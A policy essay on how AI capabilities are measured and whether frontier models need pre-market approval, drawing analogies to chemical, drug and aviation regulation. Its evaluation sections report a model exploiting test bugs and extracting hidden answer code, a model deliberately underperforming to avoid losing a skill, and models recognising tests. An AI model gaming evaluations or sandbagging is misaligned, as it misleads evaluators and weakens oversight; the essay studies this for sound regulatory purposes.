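The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker considered a key that opens his front door. If he changes the lock, the key can no longer open the door, although the key itself is the same. One reply is that the key only ever had the disposition to open locks of a certain type, and still has it. This reply is useful for AI regulation because "can break into this test network within an hour, using a code editor" will stay true of the same weights, whereas "can break into company networks" may become true or false of a model as tools and networks change.

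### What it takes for a model to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". In their sense, a model tries to add two numbers if addition is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has intentions.

Suppose a tester asks for 23 plus 34 and the model answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. A model told to answer 57 to everything, or one that had memorised the answers to a published test, would get the original question right but fail this check. The definition also explains why training a model to refuse harmful requests usually leaves the skill intact. The model tries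 less often, but it can still succeed if a user finds a prompt that gets past the refusal.

Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters and architecture, so prompts, tools and filters are part of the conditions it runs under. On their account, fine-tuning creates a different model, but if a little fine-tuning brings out a skill, the original probably had it already. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on their account, but three papers from 2026 define capability differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* treats it as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks of varying difficulty. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* defines it as a stable pattern of results across groups of similar test questions, so one failure proves little. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* defines it as a high enough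 probability of success within a computing budget.

These definitions can conflict when a model can solve a task only with a tool. For example, a model might nearly always fail to multiply two 40-digit numbers by itself but succeed when it can write and run a short program.

| Definition of capability | Can the model multiply 40-digit numbers? |
|---|---|
| Reliable success, under some conditions, when it tries | Yes, because it succeeds when it can run a program |
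| A hidden property that predicts success | Its ability is the same either way, but the tool leaves it an easier task |
| A stable pattern across similar questions | Yes in tests with the tool, no in tests without it |
| Probability of success within a budget | It depends on whether the budget includes running programs |

The philosopher David Lewis suggested another way to describe such cases in *Finkish Dispositions*, using the example of a disc that looks yellow to him. One could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the two together form a system with its own disposition. For a regulator, it makes most sense to assign the capability to the model and its tools together, because that combination is what customers use and what a company can change.

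Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, so no number of failed tests can rule a capability out.

### Gains after training

In 2022 Google's PaLM model solved about 18% of a set of school mathematics problems when the examples in its prompt showed only questions and answers. When the examples also showed the working, it solved 57%. Researchers raised the figure to 74% by sampling many answers to each problem and taking the most common one. Neither improvement required retraining the model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed such techniques in 2023 and estimated that most of them improved scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would.

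Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 are even more striking. In this test, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. A program called a harness shows the model each screen, sends its moves to the game and controls how much it can remember.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly at first. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but it already used both settings in its own products, so the official test had understated what its customers could get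 from the model.

GPT-6 Astra showed a larger gap on the day it launched. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives the model's best scores as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

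Astra achieved those two scores at different levels of reasoning effort, but that does not explain the gap. At the "high" level, it scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none". The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000, so lack of money would not have kept an outsider from getting the better result.

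ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its own developer built for it. Safety regulators usually need the second measurement, because customers and attackers will use whatever works best. If the law restricted any model that scored above 90%, whether Astra was restricted would depend on the harness used.

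These results don't prove that Astra improved after its release, since both harnesses were available at launch. A claim from Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, comes closer to showing that a model can improve after release. The company reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's harness, against an official 30.16%. But the higher score is the vendor's own figure, and the two scores may come from different sets of games. ARC Prize also cautions that games with fixed rules do not represent the real world, so a better harness might help far less with hacking or biology.

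### Three results from one set of runs

A test result also depends on what the tester counts as success. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that would take people from a few minutes to a full day.

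When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs that broke the rules | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
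| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of these results is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its recorded behaviour were the same. METR considered none of them robust, and relied on other test scores and the general trend in AI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Chemical tests can produce similar disputes, such as the hundredfold disagreement over what dose of GenX is harmless to rats. In both cases, the best way to count a result depends on what the regulator wants to know. A regulator asking whether a model can do honest programming work should count runs that broke the rules as failures, but one asking whether it can get past security controls should count finding a way to extract hidden code as a success.

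### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a rat in a study of solvent vapour, an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. In pairs with one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment.

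A model's ability to recognise a test matters most if the model then behaves differently. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a British testing group, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of multiplication problems. The model got 99% right when the documents it could read gave it a reason to do well, but 34% when they indicated that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. Because the researchers had made the motive obvious, the experiment shows that a model can hold back on a test, but not that models often do.

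METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators could rule this out only with deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide.

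Car regulators have faced a cruder version of this problem. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The EU has since added emissions tests on ordinary roads. An AI regulator could similarly compare a model's test results with records of its normal use. Evaluators could also fine-tune a copy of the model on the task being tested, which would make a hidden skill easier to detect.

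### What remains different

Toxicologists have largely standardised their test conditions. The international guideline for a 90-day inhalation study specifies at least three concentrations and a minimum number of rats in each group, and the animals normally breathe the vapour for six hours a day. The range a study has to cover is also limited, because air can hold only so much solvent vapour at a given temperature. A laboratory can therefore test close to the highest concentration of vapour a worker could breathe.

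AI evaluators have no such upper limit. They can spend $1,000 on each attempt, but an attacker might spend $10,000, and next year's harness may achieve more for the same money. The way people inhale a chemical doesn't change, but developers and hobbyists keep finding new ways to use existing models.

A test before release does not settle what a model can do, as the objection says, but it can still be useful. EPA finds rat studies useful even though they do not settle what solvent K will do to people. Claims based on AI tests need to be narrower than those based on chemical tests, and the tests need to be repeated sooner. A certificate might state that a particular set of weights failed to break into a test network in 200 attempts, using a code editor, up to $500 of computing time per attempt and the best methods known in December 2026. That would be good evidence that the model's success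 rate under those conditions was below about 1.5%. The certificate would not cover the same model with a network scanner or a better harness.

### Safety margins

Toxicologists deal with the gap between a test and the real world by dividing the dose by uncertainty factors. In its 2021 assessment of GenX, EPA reached its divisor of 3,000 by multiplying four of them:

| Reason for caution | Factor |
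|---|---|
| Some people are more sensitive than others | 10 |
| People may be more sensitive than mice, even after EPA converts the dose | 3 |
| A lifetime of exposure may do more harm than a shorter study | 10 |
| The existing studies may have missed other effects | 10 |

Dividing the starting dose of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram by 3,000 gave EPA its safe daily dose of about 0.000003.

A regulator could treat an AI test in the same way. Suppose it wants to review any model that could complete 40-hour programming jobs half the time. It might allow a factor of 3 for better harnesses, 2 for users who spend more than the testers did, and 2 for models that perform below their ability during tests. These multiply to 12, and dividing 40 hours by 12 gives 3.3 hours, so the review would apply to any model with a measured horizon above that. GPT-5.6 Sol would need the review even on the lowest of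 METR's three estimates, so the regulator would not have to decide which estimate was right.

The numbers in this example are guesses. Toxicologists can check their factors against chemicals tested in several species or for different lengths of time, but AI evaluators have little comparable data. A government institute could collect it by retesting a group of older models every six months with the latest methods and recording how much their results improved. The factors should not be too large, because a regulator that divided by 3,000 would have to review almost every model on the market. Division works for a time horizon, but a score out of 100 needs a different kind of margin.

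### Retesting and expiry dates

METR had judged that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves without permission. When OpenAI developed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether that judgement still held. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend, and found no change that would make either risk serious. Evaluators can sensibly avoid a full evaluation of every update by stating in advance which later models a conclusion covers and then checking one of them.

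An expiry date would make such checks routine. US law already requires the EPA to review each registered pesticide at least every 15 years, because the science and the way people use a product can change. AI methods change much faster, so a certificate for a powerful model might last six months. A rule for significant new uses would cover changes a company makes itself, such as adding a tool, while an expiry date would also cover better prompts and harnesses that outsiders had found since the certificate was issued.

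If a hosted model failed its retest, the company could remove a tool, give the model less time to work or withdraw it. None of these measures would work for published weights, so the safety margin for publishing them should be larger. It has to allow for every improvement in elicitation for as long as anyone might use the model.

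## Arguments for and against pre-market approval of AI models

In 1937 an American drug company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat, after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing AI models, suggests that AI may now be at the stage drugs had reached just before that disaster.

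Under the plan, a company would need approval, the strictest of the four gates, to release a large AI model or even to train it. People who favour approval have borrowed mostly from the rules for drugs, aircraft and nuclear power. They have paid less attention to the rules for industrial chemicals, although the EPA has decades of experience with products that reach it untested.

### The case for approval

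*Certified Safe* adapts the process that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses for new types of aircraft:

1. A developer that plans to exceed a compute threshold applies for permission to train, and submits a forecast of the model's abilities and a security plan.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer designs an experiment to test each one.
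3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator specifies where the company may deploy it and which safeguards must stay in place.

Pre-market approval fits AI development fairly well, because developers already design, train, test and release models in separate stages. Few models would cross the threshold for needing approval, so the regulator could examine each one closely.

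The plan also relies on companies' self-interest. A drug company earns most from its newest products, so it has good reason not to anger the agency that will judge its next one. AI companies may have even more reason, since rivals overtake a leading model within about a year. Boeing depends less on frequent approvals of new designs, and *Certified Safe* suggests this may be why the company was willing to mislead the FAA about the 737 MAX.

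Anderljung and colleagues also consider licences for both release and development, since a model can do harm before it goes on sale. They point out that US law already regulates some dangerous things at the research stage. Experimental aircraft need special certificates, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. But they would license only the riskiest AI, and they warn that premature rules could make poor standards hard to change.

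*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more gradual route. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, much as chemical companies send premanufacture notices. Later they might have to submit a safety case before training, as nuclear plant operators do before construction. Starting with notices makes sense because the regulator could learn what normal training runs look like before it had to refuse any.

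Pre-market approval briefly had support in the White House. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, said that new models should be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). But the order issued in June made review voluntary. An article in Just Security argues that the order still created a government benchmark for dangerous hacking ability, which a compulsory system would need. In October the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also called for an FDA-style system, according to Shibu's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026).

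### Doubts about the drug model

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more sceptical. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they argue that copying drug approval directly would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define, many companies may contribute to one AI system, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms. They think better tests and experience with lighter rules could make approval more workable.

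*Certified Safe* largely accepts critics' complaint of an "inapposite mapping" between AI and a world of "large samples and well-defined risks". The FDA can draw on trials with thousands of patients and a century of experience with drugs that caused harm. The FAA can require that a commercial space launch cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties, or one per 10,000 launches. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for an AI model. *Certified Safe* suggests that a regulator might instead require companies to keep risks below a clearly unacceptable level and reduce them further as far as reasonably practicable.

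This objection applies more strongly to drug-style approval than to chemical-style approval, because the EPA can issue a section 5(e) order without calculating how many people a chemical will harm.

A regulator also depends on evidence from the company it is judging. *Certified Safe* proposes that officials repeat a secret sample of the tests. It describes it as much harder to stop a company from showing officials one model and releasing another, or from secretly using an unapproved model inside the firm. Protecting whistleblowers might help, since an employee who defied his supervisors first alerted regulators to Volkswagen's emissions software.

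Other critics fear that officials would run an approval system without clear standards. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the voluntary process may already amount to an "FDA for AI". It cites OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 after a reported White House request, and complains that nobody knows what would have made such models safe enough to release. This objection is a good reason to publish the criteria, but it counts at least as strongly against informal pressure as against a statute that lets companies appeal.

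In the United States, approval also raises a free-speech question. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that licensing a tool that produces speech looks like prior restraint (censorship before publication), which American courts rarely allow. But *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an approval system's procedures would give developers enough legal protection even if the First Amendment covers language models. The free-speech objection is probably weaker for an agent that operates other people's computers than for a chatbot that writes essays.

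### The cost of each mistake

A regulator can wrongly approve a dangerous model or wrongly delay a useful one. Suppose a new model would bring the public $10 million in benefits a day, so a 90-day review would cost the public $900 million. If the model has a serious hidden danger, the review has an 80% chance of catching it. If the company hosts the model, it can switch off the dangerous function after the first attacks, which limits the damage to $5 billion. If it publishes the weights, attackers can keep using them, and the damage reaches $100 billion.

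To find the harm that a review can be expected to prevent, multiply the chance of the danger by 0.8 and then by the damage:

| Chance that the model has the danger | Harm prevented, hosted model | Harm prevented, published weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40 million | $800 million |
| 5% | $200 million | $4 billion |
| 25% | $1 billion | $20 billion |

The break-even chance, above which the review saves more than it costs, is 22.5% for the hosted model and about 1.1% for published weights. At 5%, the regulator should therefore let the company host the model without waiting but review it before the company publishes the weights. The review is worthwhile in neither case at 1% and in both at 25%.

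The figures are invented, and Carpenter and Ezell's point about unknown probabilities applies to the first column. But even if an official can't tell whether the chance of disaster is 2% or 10%, they can tell whether a company plans to publish its model's weights. A rule based on whether a release can be undone therefore requires less guesswork than one based on the chance of disaster.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that waiting for better information can make a rule useless. They compare AI to a pandemic, where closing borders helps most early on, when officials know the least. They also want rules that change as evidence arrives, which matters because early rules will often be wrong.

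Delay can also do permanent damage. A patient who dies while the FDA reviews a drug gets no benefit from its later approval. Similarly, a hospital might be attacked while regulators review a model that could have helped it find and fix the flaws in its network. If losses like these raised the cost of delay to $50 million a day, the break-even chance for published weights would rise to about 5.6%.

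### Ninety days at the pace of AI

Solvent K will be just as useful to car-parts factories after a year in EPA's queue. An AI model may be obsolete. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months. Over *t* months it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/4):

| Length of review | Growth in task length during the review |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | 1.7 times |
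| 180 days | 2.8 times |
| One year | 8 times |

If a developer submits a model that can handle 10-hour tasks, its newest internal model will handle tasks of about 17 hours by the end of a 90-day review, or about 80 hours by the end of a one-year review. A one-year review would make many releases pointless, while a 90-day review would be a real but bearable burden.

A 90-day review before release would not slow progress if the developer could train its next model during the review. The public would get each model 90 days later, but models would improve as fast as before. A 90-day wait before training would delay every later model too. If each generation took a year and brought an eightfold gain, a wait before each one would lengthen the cycle to about 15 months and cut the yearly gain to about 5.3-fold.

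Competition makes even a fixed delay harder to accept. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the White House postponed the order over fears that it would weaken America's lead over China, then cut the review from 90 days to 30. At this pace of progress, a foreign rival could gain a factor of 1.2 during a 30-day review, compared with 1.7 during a 90-day one. A long review also leaves the developer with a much better model than anyone outside can buy, so supervising internal use becomes more important.

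Chemical companies say slow reviews have already driven products away. SOCMA (2026), a trade association for makers of specialty chemicals, published a survey in August in which more than 60% of respondents reported reviews longer than a year. 82% said they had lost business, and 70% said they had cancelled projects. SOCMA was lobbying Congress to change the law at the time, and its announcement does not say how many companies answered. But EPA's own backlog makes the complaint about delay believable.

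That month more than 30 scientists, health professionals and public health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken TSCA, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). They warned that the changes would expose children to toxic chemicals and said Congress was neglecting health experts' views.

Supporters and opponents of pre-market approval worry about different mistakes, but slow review can also harm health. Nearly half of the respondents to SOCMA's survey said that delays were slowing substitutes for PFAS and other advanced chemicals. If some of those substitutes are safer, the delays prolong the public's exposure to the older chemicals. Slow approval of AI models could similarly keep people using older models with weaker safeguards.

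### Provisional clearance

A regulator can reduce the cost of delay by letting a company release a model under conditions while tests continue, as EPA does with section 5(e) orders. In the worked example, if a limited release to identified customers gives the public two-thirds of the usual benefits, the 90-day cost falls from $900 million to $300 million, and the break-even chance for a hosted model falls from 22.5% to 7.5%. This assumes the conditions prevent as much harm as keeping the model off the market would, which is plausible for a hosted model but impossible for published weights.

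In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Because testing every possible input is impractical, the agency is exploring an approach modelled on the way doctors qualify, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A device would have to pass benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge and safety, and then perform well under real or realistic conditions. MedTech Dive reports that the agency may accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after sale. These are only ideas for discussion, but they show that even the FDA, the usual model for strict approval, may need to be more flexible with AI.

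### Model, use or developer

Suppose a company trains a large AI model, uses its answers to train a small one, and sells the small one to a hospital, which connects it to medication pumps. A law with a compute threshold might cover only the large model. A law regulating medical uses would cover the hospital's system but not the company's internal use of either model. A law regulating developers would cover the training of both models but might not cover the hospital's decision to connect the small one to pumps.

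In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose making the developer the main target of regulation. Their sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. Regulators could then examine the company's security, internal use of AI and testing methods without first deciding whether a modified model counts as new.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe account risky overnight. A capable AI agent with no knowledge of biological weapons could also become dangerous when combined with a weaker model that has this knowledge, and testing either model alone would miss the problem. They add that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would reward developers for not looking for them.

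Supporters of pre-market approval think a law regulating how AI models are used would be worse. Under a 2025 Texas bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. Users also cannot detect whether a model acquired a tendency to deceive during training.

Reviewing developers instead of individual models would reduce delays, because inspectors could visit throughout the year instead of holding up every release. But a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, so someone has to review the riskiest releases individually. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly address this by suggesting that developers disclose major decisions between regular reports. They also concede that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to companies below the spending limit.

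In September 2026, by contrast, the Fifth Circuit moved chemical regulation towards assessing individual uses when it threw out EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a common solvent, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. The rule banned 40 uses and set workplace requirements for 13 more, based on EPA's finding that the solvent presented an unreasonable risk as a whole chemical. According to National Law Review, the court held that TSCA requires a separate finding for each condition of use, that a risk above zero is not automatically unreasonable, and that EPA may restrict a use only "to the extent necessary". A second article in National Law Review calls it the first appellate ruling on a rule of this kind since the 2016 amendments.

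The ruling concerns chemicals already on the market. EPA can still cite missing information as grounds for restricting a new chemical, though the first article suggests that the ruling could influence those reviews too. The court was interpreting a particular statute, not deciding how best to regulate an unfamiliar product. EPA could list 53 uses of methylene chloride after decades of experience, but no regulator could make a separate finding for every use of a general-purpose model.

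If Congress copied the wording of the Toxic Substances Control Act into an AI law, it might unintentionally let a developer argue that officials had shown a danger in hacking but not in programming, even though the same skill serves both. A court has held that EPA cannot assume workers go without protective equipment when wearing it is common. A developer could also argue, by analogy, that officials must test a model with its filters on, although an attacker would try to get past them. An AI law should therefore specify whether officials must make their findings about a model, a use or a developer, and allow them to consider foreseeable attempts to defeat the safeguards.
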